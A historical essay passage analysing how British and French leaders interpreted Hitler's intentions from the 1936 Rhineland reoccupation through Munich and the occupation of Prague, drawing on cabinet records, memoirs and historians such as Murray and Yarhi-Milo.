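Almost any German government of the period would have wanted troops back in the zone. Generals and diplomats of the Weimar Republic had regarded demilitarisation as temporary and had maintained barracks and hidden stores there. Germany was not its neighbours' equal while it could not station soldiers in Cologne, and a nationalist with limited aims could have moved troops up to the French border and sought nothing more.

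Germany needed the Rhineland even more if it planned to conquer eastern Europe. While the zone had no German troops, a German attack on Poland or Czechoslovakia would have left western Germany, including the industrial Ruhr, open to the French army. Once Germany had fortified it, France could help its eastern allies only by fighting through prepared defences. For this reason, the historian Gerhard Weinberg called the demilitarised Rhineland the "single most important guarantee of peace in Europe".

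Like conscription a year earlier, the march was therefore risky for Germany but ambiguous about its aims. If a Germany with limited aims had a 90 per cent chance of reoccupying the Rhineland, and one with unlimited aims was certain to, then someone who put the chance of unlimited aims at 30 per cent on 6 March should have raised it only to about 32 per cent by 8 March.

Britain was preparing to give up the demilitarized zone in negotiations, and Hitler's foreign minister, Neurath, thought quiet diplomacy would obtain it. Hitler did not know how far British thinking had gone, but he chose to risk war for something Neurath expected to get without one. The way he acted suggests that he liked surprise and had little regard for signed agreements, but it does not settle how much territory he wanted. He also had reasons at home to prefer a dramatic success. The economy was in difficulty, and three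 weeks later he held a referendum on the reoccupation and claimed 99 per cent of the vote.

### Paris: general mobilisation or nothing

The French government was a caretaker cabinet under Albert Sarraut, with an election six weeks away. When it met on the morning of 7 March, the war minister, General Louis Maurin, said that a limited, temporary show of force would achieve nothing. He wanted general mobilisation and, if possible, British support. According to the foreign minister, Pierre-Étienne Flandin, this drew loud protests, because mobilising the whole country just before an election seemed insane. Georges Mandel, the minister of posts, pressed for immediate action to expel the Germans, but the cabinet took none.

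Maurin argued, plausibly, that the government would be ridiculous if it called up a million men and then sent them home after Hitler refused to leave. But he saw only a choice between mass mobilization and doing nothing partly because the army he and his predecessors had built relied on fortifications and recalled reservists, and had no force ready for a quick advance. Before the crisis, he had told parliament that it would be mad to advance beyond the Maginot Line after spending billions on it. On 17 February he had written that using France's right to enter the demilitarized zone might be against its interests, because France could look like the aggressor and face Germany alone.

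The figures given to ministers further discouraged a military response. French military intelligence estimated German strength in the zone at about 295,000, but it had counted police and Nazi party formations as regular soldiers. The exaggerated estimate suited generals who did not want to march. According to the historian Jean-Baptiste Duroselle, Maurin gave his advice without having seen intelligence that German forces were much weaker than Hitler claimed. General Maurice Gamelin, the chief of staff, warned that mobilisation would cost 30 million francs a day and might lead to full-scale war. France was already in a financial crisis, and investors frightened by the reoccupation were moving money out of the country.

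### London: disbelief was not the obstacle

Eden sent the Cabinet a memorandum on 8 March, extracts of which appear in *The Organisation of Collective Self-Defence*. He wrote that "the myth is now exploded" that Hitler repudiated only treaties imposed by force, and that Britain had to expect him to repudiate any treaty once it became inconvenient and Germany was strong enough. Eden then recommended as broad and lasting a settlement with Germany as possible while Hitler was still in the mood for one, and wrote that "we must discourage any military action by France against Germany."

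These positions are in tension but do not quite contradict each other. Eden tried to sort agreements by what Britain would lose if Hitler broke them. He considered agreements dangerous if both sides made concessions, because Germany might withdraw its concessions while Britain kept its word. He put arms limits, colonies and Austria in this group, but conceded that agreements on them might still be worth seeking. He had explained clearly why Hitler's signature was unreliable, but he had no firm rule for when to seek it.

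Eden was also annoyed at losing a bargaining counter, since Britain had meant to trade away the demilitarised zone and Hitler had simply taken it. He worried most that France could hold Britain to Locarno and ask it to help drive the Germans out. He took comfort from Flandin's statement that France would not act alone.

Flandin sounded firmer when Eden and Lord Halifax, a fellow minister, met him in Paris on 10 March. *Conclusions of a Meeting of the Cabinet* (1936) records their report to the British Cabinet the following evening. The French and Belgians wanted to go to the League and then, if Germany still refused to withdraw its troops, move by stages from economic sanctions to military action. Paul van Zeeland, the Belgian prime minister, thought the risk of war was remote if they acted at once, but war was certain within two years if they did not. Halifax said the French were as anxious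 as the British to avoid fighting and were convinced that Germany would not resist. Some ministers were very sceptical of this.

There was reason to doubt the French ministers who predicted an easy success. A general at home was telling them to mobilise everyone, and they needed Britain to share the risk. Expressing confidence about German weakness was useful with a reluctant ally, whether or not they felt it.

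Stanley Baldwin, the prime minister, feared that the French plan would start another great war. He said the allies might crush Germany with Russian help, but Germany would then probably turn communist. The service ministers reported that Britain's land, sea and air forces were in a poor position at home and in home waters. The chiefs of staff had warned that Britain could send France only two poorly equipped divisions, after three weeks' preparation.

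Nobody at the meeting defended Hitler's good faith. Eden said he shared the French conviction that a rearmed Germany might start a serious war in three years. London and Paris disagreed less about the harm of missing a threat than about the harm of acting. London expected a war if French troops marched, while Paris said it expected Germany to withdraw.

Public opinion narrowed the choice further. Ministers told one another that most of the public saw no reason to object to German troops in the Rhineland, and that ex-servicemen were strongly anti-French. Eden wrote in *The Eden Memoirs* that not one man in a thousand was prepared to take physical action alongside France. A politician's memoirs are weak evidence of what he could have done, but the Cabinet's record from the week of the crisis supports his account. So does the diary of Harold Nicolson, a member of Parliament, who described the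 mood of the Commons on 23 March as "terribly pro-German, which means afraid of war". South Africa and Canada also made clear that they would not fight over the zone.

On 8 March, the day after German troops entered the Rhineland, the war secretary, Alfred Duff Cooper, told the German ambassador that the British would fight if Germany invaded France but would not take up arms over the Rhineland. Britain thereby lost any advantage it might have gained from keeping Germany uncertain about its response.

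Yarhi-Milo found that Eden, Robert Vansittart and other Foreign Office officials took the march as a credible signal that Germany was determined to overturn the existing order, while Neville Chamberlain, then chancellor of the exchequer, and others in the Cabinet continued to see its aims as opportunistic and limited. Vansittart's case shows that believing Hitler had aggressive aims did not necessarily lead to action. He had warned about Germany for years, and by that spring he thought Hitler wanted to conquer the world. He still supported Eden's efforts to calm the crisis because British rearmament had barely begun, and he wanted an alliance with France for the next crisis.

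### Asking for proof

The Cabinet authorised Eden to ask Hitler to show good faith. Since Hitler had said he wanted new peace pacts, he should withdraw all but a symbolic force, and should neither reinforce it nor build fortifications while the powers negotiated. This was a sensible test, because Germany could have complied at little military risk if it only wanted its sovereignty recognised, but not if it needed a fortified frontier.

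According to Hansard, the Locarno powers then made a longer list of proposals, including that Germany take its complaint about the Franco-Soviet treaty to the Permanent Court of International Justice at The Hague, send no more troops and stop work on fortifications. They also proposed that an international force occupy a narrow strip on the German side of the border. Germany rejected whatever it considered inconsistent with full equality, as The Spectator reported, and repeated its offers of non-aggression pacts.

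The refusal was evidence against Hitler, but it was not conclusive, because the powers had also required foreign soldiers on German soil alone, which a proud government with limited aims would have refused too. The ban on fortifications was a much better test, and Germany was soon building the defences that became known as the Siegfried Line.

### The preventive war that nobody fought

A state starts a preventive war when it expects a rival to grow stronger and prefers to fight before that happens. In *The Preventive War That Never Happened*, Norrin Ripsman and Jack Levy (2007) ask why neither Britain nor France fought one against Germany in the 1930s. In theory, conditions should have been close to ideal, because Germany was rising fast, its leader had announced his aims, and its army was weak for several years.

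A rough calculation shows how the choice between fighting now and waiting depends on the probability of a later war. Suppose a government values its present security at 100 and expects any war to reduce that value by 40. It has a 90 per cent chance of winning now and a 60 per cent chance in three years' time. Fighting now is worth 90 − 40 = 50. Waiting is worth 60 − 40 = 20 if war comes anyway and 100 if it never comes. If *q* is the probability that war comes, waiting is worth 20*q* + 100(1 − *q*), so fighting now is better only if *q* is above 62.5 per cent. If the government believes an adversary's declared aim, it will raise its estimate of *q*.

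Suppose the government has fallen behind but is rearming, so that it has a 50 per cent chance of winning now and a 70 per cent chance later. Fighting now is worth 10, while waiting is worth 30 even if war is certain. The government can therefore be right to wait even if it believes Hitler meant everything he wrote in *Mein Kampf*.

Ripsman and Levy argue that British leaders saw an advantage in delay because they hoped to catch up with Germany by the end of the decade. Their argument rests on how leaders perceived the balance of power, and those perceptions were often too pessimistic. French leaders had more reason to fight early, since they expected Germany's larger population and industry to put France at a growing disadvantage. But they would not fight without Britain, so no preventive war took place.

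The Cabinet discussion of 11 March supports this account but also contains the best objection to it. As Ripsman and Levy would predict, Baldwin complained that Britain had been caught at a disadvantage because a democracy needs time to accept rearmament, and said the French ought to welcome the forces Britain was about to have. But Duff Cooper pointed out that in three years Germany would have 100 divisions and a powerful fleet, so Britain's relative position would be no better. The minutes record no reply. His remark alone does not overturn a study of several years of policy, and he was not discussing air defence, where Britain expected to gain most. It does show that the minister responsible for the army doubted that waiting would help Britain, and his colleagues still chose delay. Some of them may have wanted to avoid a war first and found the military reason afterwards.

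### Would Hitler have retreated?

Many later writers have treated March 1936 as the last chance to stop Hitler with little bloodshed. Shirer thought a French advance would have brought down Hitler and his regime without the risk of a serious war. His claim has three parts, which need separate evidence: that the German army was too weak to win, that Hitler would have withdrawn it rather than let it fight, and that withdrawal would have ended his rule.

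Germany's military weakness is well attested. General Ludwig Beck, the chief of the general staff, warned Hitler before the march that the army was not ready to fight the French. When German reconnaissance reported French soldiers gathering at the border, the war minister, Werner von Blomberg, begged Hitler to pull out. During the Spanish Civil War, an officer who had served in the war ministry during the crisis told the journalist H. R. Knickerbocker that a French mobilisation alone would have forced a retreat. The officer was anonymous, but he spoke before Germany's defeat gave its generals a reason to revise the story.

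Testimony about what Hitler would have done is less reliable. His interpreter, Paul Schmidt, recalled him saying that if the French had marched, the Germans would have had to withdraw with their tails between their legs. But Hitler liked to tell his entourage how steady his nerve had been, and greater danger made the story more impressive. General Heinz Guderian told French officers after the war that French intervention would have sunk Germany and toppled Hitler, but as a defeated general he may have wanted to shift some of the blame to the French.

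The Nuremberg evidence came from men on trial. Alfred Jodl, a senior staff officer, testified that the French covering army could have destroyed the German force. In July 1946 his counsel, Franz Exner, argued that the generals had felt like gamblers over the Rhineland, and that none of them had contemplated offensive action before the war. The newspaper report *No Guilt Felt* shows that Exner was defending Jodl against a charge of planning aggression. The testimony may be true, but it helped the defence, because a general who had feared the French in 1936 looked less like an aggressor.

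Hitler's actions at the time point to a more cautious conclusion. Blomberg's alarm nearly persuaded him to withdraw, but Neurath urged him to hold on. Hitler then told Blomberg that they would wait to see whether the French crossed the border, so he had not decided to leave at the first sign of resistance. The historian D. C. Watt, who examined the German plans in the 1960s, disputed the common belief that the troops had orders to retreat at once. He argued that they were to fight as they withdrew. A French advance would probably have succeeded, but some Germans would probably have fired on it, and neither government could have known how far the fighting would spread.

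The predicted fall of the regime is the weakest part of the claim. It usually assumes that the generals would have turned on Hitler, since Beck and the army commander, Werner von Fritsch, later came into conflict with him. The American historian Ernest May found no evidence of such opposition in early 1936. The officers wanted the Rhineland remilitarised and differed from Hitler only over timing. J. T. Emmerson, who wrote a history of the crisis, thought relations between Hitler and his generals were never friendlier than in 1935 and 1936.

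The argument also has a difficulty that its supporters seldom notice. The Spectator's *News of the Week* (1936) remarked on 13 March that France and its allies seemed ready to press demands that Hitler could hardly accept without risking his whole regime. If a retreat would have finished him, he had a strong reason to fight, which makes it less certain that he would have retreated.

Hitler had backed down once before. In July 1934 Austrian Nazis murdered their country's chancellor and tried to seize power. Mussolini sent troops to the frontier, and Hitler disowned the attempt. He stayed in office with his aims unchanged, and he annexed Austria less than four years later, after Mussolini had become his friend. The comparison is imperfect, because Hitler could blame the Austrians in 1934, whereas he had announced the Rhineland march himself to a cheering parliament. But it is the closest one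 available, and it suggests that a forced retreat from the Rhineland would have bought time.

Delaying Germany would have been valuable. After the march, Belgium gave up its alliance with France and returned to neutrality, which ruled out joint planning against a German attack. Winston Churchill, then out of office, predicted on 6 April that a line of forts opposite France would free the main German forces to attack through Belgium and Holland, as they did in 1940. A successful French advance might have delayed these developments by a year or two. To delay them for longer, France would have had to keep an army in the Rhineland or be willing to send one back each time the Germans returned, and its war minister did not want to send one in the first place.

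### What kind of precedent it is

The events of March 1936 make a stronger case for enforcing treaties than for believing what Hitler wrote in *Mein Kampf*. France could have justified a response without the book, because German troops had entered a zone that Germany had freely agreed to keep free of troops. Foreigners could try to count those troops, and France could have demanded their withdrawal, which was easy to state and verify. If the French army had marched in 1933 because of Hitler's writings, it would have had no comparable breach to cite and no obvious time to withdraw. Some accounts say that Poland's leader, Józef Piłsudski, sounded out the French that year about such a war, but historians dispute this.

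In 1936, Mein Kampf gave observers a reason to read the remilitarization of the Rhineland, an ambiguous act, as preparation for a move east. A declared aim like this only adds weight to conduct that is already alarming, and the Rhineland offers very little support for attacking a rival over its words alone.

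## Munich and the assurances that were believed, 1937 to 1939

Neville Chamberlain had seen the march into the Rhineland as opportunism, and he still thought German aims were limited when he became prime minister in May 1937. He wanted to find out what Germany would settle for and grant it by negotiation. That November Lord Halifax, a senior minister but not yet foreign secretary, met Hitler on what the government called a private visit.

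### First impressions

Halifax talked with Hitler for three hours on 19 November at Berchtesgaden, Hitler's home in the Bavarian Alps. He let Hitler know that Britain would accept peaceful changes in Austria, Czechoslovakia and Danzig, a German-speaking city under the League's protection. Halifax told reporters he hoped any door he had opened would stay open, according to Papers Past's *Unofficial Talks in Germany*. Five days after the meeting, he told the Cabinet that the Germans had "no policy of immediate adventure", as Yarhi-Milo found in the minutes.

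Two weeks before Halifax arrived, Hitler had told his military chiefs that he meant to conquer Austria and Czechoslovakia, possibly in 1938. Halifax had no access to Hossbach's (1937) record of that meeting, but he mistakenly treated Hitler's manner as evidence of his plans. Hitler had good reason to seem patient with a visitor who was offering him peaceful changes, so the conversation would have gone much the same whether or not he was planning a war.

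Sir Nevile Henderson, who replaced Phipps as ambassador in Berlin in the spring of 1937, said in advance what would change his mind. That July he wrote to Eden that he would not believe Germany had aggressive intentions against Britain unless it went back on the naval agreement of 1935. Until then, he thought, Britain had to trust Germany. The test was clear but badly chosen, because a Germany that planned to conquer eastern Europe would want to keep Britain quiet, and honouring a naval limit was a good way to do so. Hitler did denounce the agreement in April 1939, but by then he had already taken Austria and the Czech lands.

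German troops entered Austria on 12 March 1938, to cheering crowds. Halifax, by now foreign secretary, and Chamberlain both thought this showed that Hitler's aims were limited. Chamberlain told a Cabinet committee that taking all of Czechoslovakia would contradict Hitler's own policy of bringing Germans into the Reich and excluding other nationalities. He was predicting Hitler's next move from a declared aim, the racial unity that Hitler preached in public, and he overlooked the demand for other peoples' land in *Mein Kampf*.

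Chamberlain also had a military reason, which did not depend on trusting Hitler, for staying out of a war over Czechoslovakia. He wrote to his sister on 20 March that anyone who looked at the map could see Britain and France were unable to save the country if Germany wanted to overrun it. He had therefore given up the idea of guaranteeing it. The military historian Williamson Murray (2014), who quotes the letter, thinks Chamberlain drew the wrong strategic conclusion from the map.

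### The Sudeten crisis

About three million German speakers lived in the Sudetenland. Their main party, led by Konrad Henlein, demanded autonomy with Hitler's support. In August 1938 Germany called up reservists, kept conscripts past their release date and drafted labour to finish its western fortifications. Chamberlain told Parliament that other countries were bound to see this as partial mobilisation (Hansard, *Commons Chamber*, 1938). Because these measures disrupted civilian life across Germany, they were good evidence that Hitler would fight for the Sudetenland, but much weaker evidence of what he would do afterwards.

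Britain answered with deliberately mild warnings. In March Chamberlain had said only that a war over Czechoslovakia would probably spread to countries with no treaty obligation to fight, and ministers repeated this in August. Henderson gave the message to several Nazi leaders at the Nuremberg rally in September, but the government decided against a personal warning to Hitler in case it had the opposite effect. A few days earlier, Henderson (1938), in *Extract from a letter from Nevile Henderson*, had put the chances of a peaceful speech from Hitler at about even and asked whether the Foreign Office could get newspapers to "write up Hitler as an apostle of Peace". He presumably hoped that flattery would make Hitler behave better. Chamberlain nonetheless relied on Henderson's reports, and in July had advised the Cabinet to trust the ambassador's account over unchecked stories from unofficial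 sources.

In his closing speech at Nuremberg on 12 September, Hitler promised the Sudeten Germans the Reich's support. Riots followed, in which Czechoslovak officials counted 21 dead. Chamberlain offered to fly to Germany and met Hitler at Berchtesgaden on the 15th. Hitler told him that the Sudeten Germans must be free to join Germany and that he would risk a world war rather than wait. Chamberlain believed this so completely that he asked why Hitler had let him come all that way. Hitler replied that if Britain accepted self-determination, they could discuss how to carry it out.

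On 19 September Chamberlain described the meeting in another letter to his sister, which Yarhi-Milo quotes. He thought he saw hardness and ruthlessness in Hitler's face but had the impression of "a man who could be relied upon when he had given his word".

Chamberlain told the British Cabinet the same day that Édouard Daladier, the French prime minister, suspected that Hitler wanted to dismember Czechoslovakia completely and dominate central and south-eastern Europe. According to the minutes, some British ministers had the same thought. Daladier wanted more than Hitler's assurance, so he asked Britain to guarantee whatever remained of Czechoslovakia after it gave up the Sudeten districts.

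The ministers accepted the guarantee without much idea of how to honour it. Leslie Hore-Belisha, the war secretary, said that the reduced Czechoslovakia would be economically unstable and impossible to defend, and that the plan only postponed "the evil day". Duff Cooper, who had moved from the War Office to the Admiralty, agreed, but found war so appalling that he favoured postponing it. Lord Hailsham thought the guarantee impossible to carry out. Several ministers worried that Britain might have to act alone, and some wanted wording that would prevent this. Chamberlain conceded the practical difficulty and said the guarantee would be valuable mainly as a deterrent, although he also said that Hitler would keep his word.

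### Godesberg and Halifax's change of mind

Under heavy British and French pressure, Czechoslovakia agreed on 21 September to give up the districts where more than half the people were German. Chamberlain took this plan to Hitler at Godesberg the next day, expecting a quiet talk about procedure. Hitler rejected it as too slow and too easy for the Czechs to evade. He demanded that German troops occupy the territory by 1 October and that a plebiscite in November settle the frontier. Voting would be open only to people who had been living in the area in 1918. The *Note of meeting of U.K. and Dominions representatives* records that some of the districts he wanted at once had no German majority.

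In May 1938 Hitler told his generals that he would smash Czechoslovakia. Britain and France later forced Czechoslovakia to grant what he had asked for at Berchtesgaden, which should have nearly satisfied him if he had cared only about bringing the Sudeten Germans into the Reich. Instead he raised his terms in a way that would cripple the Czechoslovak army's ability to resist and humiliate its government. Chamberlain accepted the innocent explanation that Hitler had really expected the Czechs to stall, and he assured the Commons that he did not think for a moment that Hitler had deliberately deceived him.

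Before they parted, Hitler told Chamberlain privately that the Sudetenland was his last territorial ambition in Europe and that he did not want people of other races in the Reich. He added that colonies were an awkward question but "not a matter for war". When Chamberlain reported this to the Commons on 28 September, some members laughed and one called out "Spain". Chamberlain rebuked them, saying that these were words "which count in the long run and ought to be fully weighed".

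On 25 September Halifax told the Cabinet that he could not rid his mind of the fact that Hitler "had given us nothing" and was dictating terms as if he had won a war. Chamberlain wrote to him that this "complete change of view" since the night before was "a horrible blow". Halifax had changed his mind by comparing what each side had conceded since Berchtesgaden, not by learning anything new about *Mein Kampf*. Yarhi-Milo reports that other ministers also gave more weight to Hitler's record of broken promises than to Chamberlain's impression of his character.

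The next evening, in a speech at the Sportpalast arena in Berlin, Hitler repeated in public what he had told Chamberlain in private. "This is the last territorial claim which I have to make in Europe", he declared, and said he wanted no Czechs. Airminded's *Tuesday, 27 September 1938* reproduces the Daily Mail's headlines, which put this promise alongside his threat to take the Sudetenland by force from 1 October. Hitler also praised his pact with Poland, which he would invade eleven months later, and said the two peoples had to live together because neither could do away with the other.

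Britain briefly took a harder line, telling Hitler on 27 September that if France went to war for Czechoslovakia, Britain would feel obliged to support it. In a broadcast that Beers and Politics reprints, Chamberlain said that he could not take the whole empire into a war simply for a small nation with a powerful neighbour, but that he would resist any nation he was convinced meant to dominate the world by force. He already accepted the principle that people now accuse him of ignoring, but he did not think Hitler met the condition.

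### The Munich agreement

Hitler agreed to a conference at Munich on 29 September. He, Chamberlain, Daladier and Mussolini signed the agreement early the next morning, without a Czechoslovak representative at the table. Papers Past's *Munich Agreement* and the Czech Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Munich Pact* (1938) carry the text. Its main terms were:

- Czechoslovakia would begin leaving the Sudetenland on 1 October and finish by 10 October, without destroying any installations.
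- German troops would occupy four zones in stages by 7 October. An international commission would choose the remaining mainly German districts, which they would occupy by the 10th.
- The commission would organise plebiscites in doubtful areas and determine the final frontier.
- People could choose to move into or out of the transferred territory within six months.
- Czechoslovakia would, within four weeks, discharge Sudeten Germans who wished to leave its army and police, and free Sudeten political prisoners.
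- Britain and France stood by their offer to guarantee the new frontiers. Germany and Italy would add their own guarantees once the claims of the Polish and Hungarian minorities were out of the way.

At Munich, Hitler accepted a slower occupation than he had demanded at Godesberg, as well as a commission. Winston Churchill mocked the difference on 5 October, in a speech published by the International Churchill Society. He said Hitler had demanded £1 at pistol point, then £2, and had finally settled for £1 17s. 6d. and the rest in promises of goodwill. The concessions turned out to be worth even less than Churchill suggested. Malcolm MacDonald, a British minister, told dominion representatives that most of the Czechoslovak fortifications lay outside the four zones and that the commission might confine Germany to roughly the area in the Anglo-French plan. But the commission gave way to Germany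 on most points and never held the plebiscites. McEnchroe notes in *Munich Agreement* that Czechoslovakia lost its ring of forts and much of its industry.

On the morning of 30 September, Chamberlain had Hitler sign a second paper, which committed Britain and Germany to consult each other over future disputes. He read it out on his return to Britain, and later that day he claimed to have brought back "peace for our time" (Chamberlain, 1938). Duff Cooper, who had accepted postponement eleven days earlier, resigned.

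### Which of Hitler's words Chamberlain believed

Chamberlain believed much of what Hitler said. He flew to Germany because he believed the threat to start a war over the Sudetenland. He believed Hitler's account of his racial principles, and predicted from it that the Czechs were safe. He also believed the promise that there would be no more demands. That promise contradicted Hitler's older statements about land in the east, which Chamberlain set aside. The usual lesson of Munich, that Chamberlain should have believed what Hitler said, would not have helped him choose between them.

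The assurances had some apparent advantages over the book. They were recent and specific, and Hitler had repeated them both privately and in front of a huge audience. Chamberlain seems to have given particular weight to the private ones. But a private statement is better evidence only if the speaker has no reason to mislead the listener. Hitler had a reason at Godesberg, because Chamberlain was the man most likely to get him the Sudetenland without a war.

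Hitler had kept one promise, made at Berchtesgaden and repeated at Godesberg, not to attack while talks continued. Chamberlain emphasized this to the Commons. But Hitler's orders of 30 May required his forces to be ready by 1 October, so waiting until the end of September hardly affected his plans.

Believing Hitler's hostile statements over his friendly ones would have worked for Chamberlain in 1938, but it is a poor general rule. A leader with limited aims also reassures the people he is bargaining with, and may have written something bloodthirsty when he was younger. A government that always discounted such reassurance could never make peace with anyone. Halifax's method on 25 September was better, because he looked at how Hitler acted when Britain conceded Hitler's declared aim.

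Halifax later denied that ministers had been credulous, telling the House of Lords in March 1939 that they had always known the difference between belief and hope. The speech is included in ibiblio's *Documents Concerning German-Polish Relations and the Outbreak of Hostilities*. His claim may have been true of Halifax himself, but it is hard to reconcile with the letter of 19 September, in which Chamberlain had no policy to defend and was telling his sister what he thought. Chamberlain was not completely certain, though. He told ministers that September that the crucial question was whether Hitler was truthful in saying he wanted racial unity and not the domination of Europe. He was right to ask this, and he relied on his own reading of Hitler for the answer.

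### The winter before Prague

Three weeks after Munich, Hitler secretly ordered his forces to prepare to crush the rest of Czechoslovakia. British officials did not know this, but their opinion of him was already worsening. By December the Foreign Office had concluded that he and most of his party regarded Britain as "Enemy No. 1". Intelligence reports over the winter warned that he might attack in the west, and Halifax thought the reports agreed with one another too closely to ignore.

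Henderson dismissed the reports. On 18 February 1939 he told Halifax that Hitler was not contemplating any adventures and that stories to the contrary had no real foundation. On 9 March he wrote that Hitler, as an individual, was as likely to keep his word as any other foreign statesman. Chamberlain shared his optimism. Both men were right to doubt these rumours, since Germany did not attack in the west that winter, but went on to trust Hitler himself. German troops were in Prague six days after Henderson's second letter.

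### What the occupation of Prague showed

Hitler used a crisis in Slovakia as his pretext. The Slovak leaders declared independence on 14 March, and the Czechoslovak president, Emil Hácha, travelled to Berlin that evening. German SS units had entered two Czech towns before he arrived. Hácha signed away his country under the threat of bombing, and on 16 March Hitler proclaimed a German protectorate over Bohemia and Moravia.

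Halifax told the Lords that until after Munich one could argue that Hitler had kept to his own principle of uniting Germans and leaving others out. Now Hitler had put some eight million Czechs under German rule, supposedly to protect a minority of 250,000 Germans. Chamberlain made the same distinction at Birmingham on 17 March. He argued that there had been something to be said for changing the situation in the Rhineland, Austria and the Sudetenland, but that putting Czechs under German rule was in a different category.

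The occupation of Prague was much stronger evidence than the Rhineland, as the same calculation shows. Suppose someone again starts with a 30 per cent estimate that Germany's aims were unlimited. If a Germany with unlimited aims had a 50 per cent chance of occupying Prague that spring, and one that only wanted to unite Germans had a 2 per cent chance, the occupation should raise that estimate to about 91 per cent, whereas the Rhineland had raised it by only two points.

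Those figures assume only two kinds of Germany, but others were possible. Murray thinks economic trouble helped persuade Hitler to seize the Czech lands, which had arms, factories and foreign exchange. A government might have wanted those without wanting Russia. The occupation of Prague showed that Hitler would not keep to the limit he had declared, but not where he would stop. Halifax went further and told the Cabinet on 18 March that the real issue was Germany's attempt to dominate the world.

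Hitler's assurances of September 1938 eventually became useful evidence because they were precise, whereas vague professions of peace would have been hard to refute. "We don't want any Czechs" was a prediction about his own conduct, and within six months he had made it false. Chamberlain read these promises out one by one at Birmingham and asked what reliance anyone could place on others from the same source. Yarhi-Milo adds that Chamberlain took the broken promises as a personal betrayal. He wrote to his sister that it was impossible to deal with Hitler after Hitler had broken his assurances.

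British policy changed in about two weeks. On 15 March Chamberlain told the Commons that the promised guarantee no longer applied, because Slovakia's declaration of independence had ended the state it was meant to protect. This first statement was so restrained that he had to justify its tone at Birmingham. In *Coming War, March–September 1939*, Self reads the Birmingham speech as a hint of a new policy, although Chamberlain still refused new and unspecified commitments in it. The government cancelled a trade visit to Berlin and called Henderson home. On 18 March Chamberlain told the Cabinet that he could no longer negotiate with the Nazi regime on the old basis, and two days later ministers were discussing how to make Germany fight on two fronts. On 31 March he promised Poland all the support in Britain's power if it had to fight for its independence, in a statement that opens The British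 War Blue Book's *Anglo-Polish Agreement*.

Henderson never fully accepted that he had been wrong to try. In a 1940 memoir (reissued by Distributed Proofreaders Canada, 2019), he admitted that he had kept hoping until 15 March 1939. He argued that the attempt had lost nothing, and that without it Britain would not have entered the war with a united empire and the sympathy of neutral countries. He had a point about unity, since Canada and South Africa had been reluctant to fight over Germany's earlier moves but both joined the war in September 1939. His claim that nothing had been lost depends on what happened to the military balance.

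### Would 1938 have been a better year to fight?

Chamberlain's defenders say that Munich gave Britain a year to prepare. Murray replies that Germany gained more from the year than Britain and France did.

| | September 1938 | September 1939 |
|---|---|---|
| German armoured divisions | Three, with light tanks | Six, with the first medium tanks |
| Czechoslovak army | Over a million men mobilised | Gone, with its weapons in German hands |
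| Soviet Union | Allied to France and Czechoslovakia, but evasive | Supplying Germany under a pact |
| British fighters | About five squadrons of modern Hurricanes | More than twenty squadrons of Hurricanes and Spitfires |
| British radar | A few stations around the Thames approaches | A chain along most of the east and south-east coast |

The case for fighting in 1938 is strong on land. The Smart Set's *Before It's Too Late* describes the Czechoslovak mobilisation, which took five days, and the army had modern equipment and mountainous terrain to defend. Murray says that Germany had barely enough divisions for a campaign against Czechoslovakia and only a handful to spare against France. After Germany occupied Prague, it equipped four infantry divisions with captured Czech weapons, and three of the ten armoured divisions that attacked France in May 1940 used Czech tanks.

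Germany was also short of nearly every raw material except coal. The Reich Defence Committee reported that continuing the strain past 10 October 1938 would have made an economic catastrophe inevitable. In early 1939 Hitler cut the armed forces' steel by 30 per cent and their aluminium by 47 per cent. A British blockade would have hurt Germany far more in 1938, before Soviet supplies were available. Murray claims only that the German economy could not have supported a major war, not that it would have collapsed.

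The case for delay is stronger when it comes to air power. Most British fighter squadrons still flew biplanes in 1938, and the public expected bombers to destroy cities within days. Purves (1967), in *British Estimates of German Military Strength and Intentions 1934-1939*, found that the government's estimates of the German air force were usually closer to the truth than those in the press. Ministers were mainly wrong about what the aircraft could do. The bombers would have had to fly from Germany, which did not yet hold bases in the Low Countries or France, and only a little over half of Germany's combat aircraft were ready for operations. One German air staff officer thought his force could inflict only pinpricks on Britain.

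Britain's new fighters and radar would therefore matter most if Germany took control of the Channel coast. Delay improved Britain's chances of surviving the fall of France, but it also gave Germany the tanks and supplies that made France's fall more likely.

Murray's argument is weaker on what the allies would have done with their advantage. German weakness in the west would have helped only if France had attacked, and he describes the French army as stuck in the methods of the First World War. When Germany invaded Poland in 1939, the French advanced a few miles and withdrew. They might have done the same in 1938 while Germany defeated the Czechs. Poland might have joined either side, and Soviet help was doubtful. According to the Cabinet minutes, Chamberlain told union and Labour leaders in September 1938 that Moscow would do nothing until France was at war and would then take the matter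 to the League of Nations.

Chamberlain insisted in March 1939 that nobody could have saved Czechoslovakia from invasion. He was probably right, but Murray's case does not depend on saving it. Britain and France could have lost Czechoslovakia and still have fought Germany on better terms than they did in 1940. The evidence about armies and supplies suggests that 1938 was the better year to begin a long war, though a government facing a divided country might have struggled to sustain it.

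The Cabinet did not make this comparison. Oliver Stanley, the trade minister, asked what the balance would look like if Britain gave up Czechoslovakia and had to fight a year later, but he asked so late that the chiefs of staff never finished an answer. On 23 September they produced a more hopeful paper that expressed confidence in the eventual outcome of a war. Britain also did not use the following months as a government buying time would have. Chamberlain claimed at Birmingham that he had accelerated and expanded the defence programme after Munich, but Murray found that the Cabinet ordered more fighters only by stretching a two-year contract to three years, without raising the rate of production. Murray also found that Chamberlain resisted a larger army budget until late February 1939.

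## Why the warnings did not change policy

For about twenty years after the war, most writers explained British policy by the failings of the men who made it. Winston Churchill's memoirs and several influential histories of the late 1940s blamed cowardice, naivety or incompetence. The government opened its 1930s files at the end of the 1960s, and historians could then read what ministers had known about German arms and British finances. *New Perspectives on Appeasement* (1988) traces how much the files changed historians' explanations, and criticizes scholars of international relations for repeating the old ones. Scholars still disagree about why a Cabinet that had Rumbold's summary of *Mein Kampf* acted as it did, and their explanations imply different remedies.

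### Wishful thinking

On the traditional account, ministers thought Hitler had limited grievances and would settle down once these were met. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Remembering the Outbreak of the Second World War* (2019) adds a motive for believing this. If concessions could satisfy Germany, Britain would avoid an arms race and a promise to defend allies in Europe. Ministers therefore had a reason, apart from the evidence, to want to believe Hitler's grievances were limited.

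Chamberlain's letters from September 1938 support this account, but his statement to the Cabinet on 18 March 1939, three days after Germany occupied Prague, is better evidence. In the minutes, which Yarhi-Milo quotes, he said that until a week earlier the government had assumed that, although the dictators had aims, "those aims were limited". He was speaking in secret to people who had shared that assumption, and they would have known if he had made it up.

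The historian Niall Ferguson thinks it was never difficult to say what Hitler wanted, because Hitler repeatedly said so. But Hitler also repeatedly said he wanted something else, and wishful thinkers mistakenly believed the more comfortable account.

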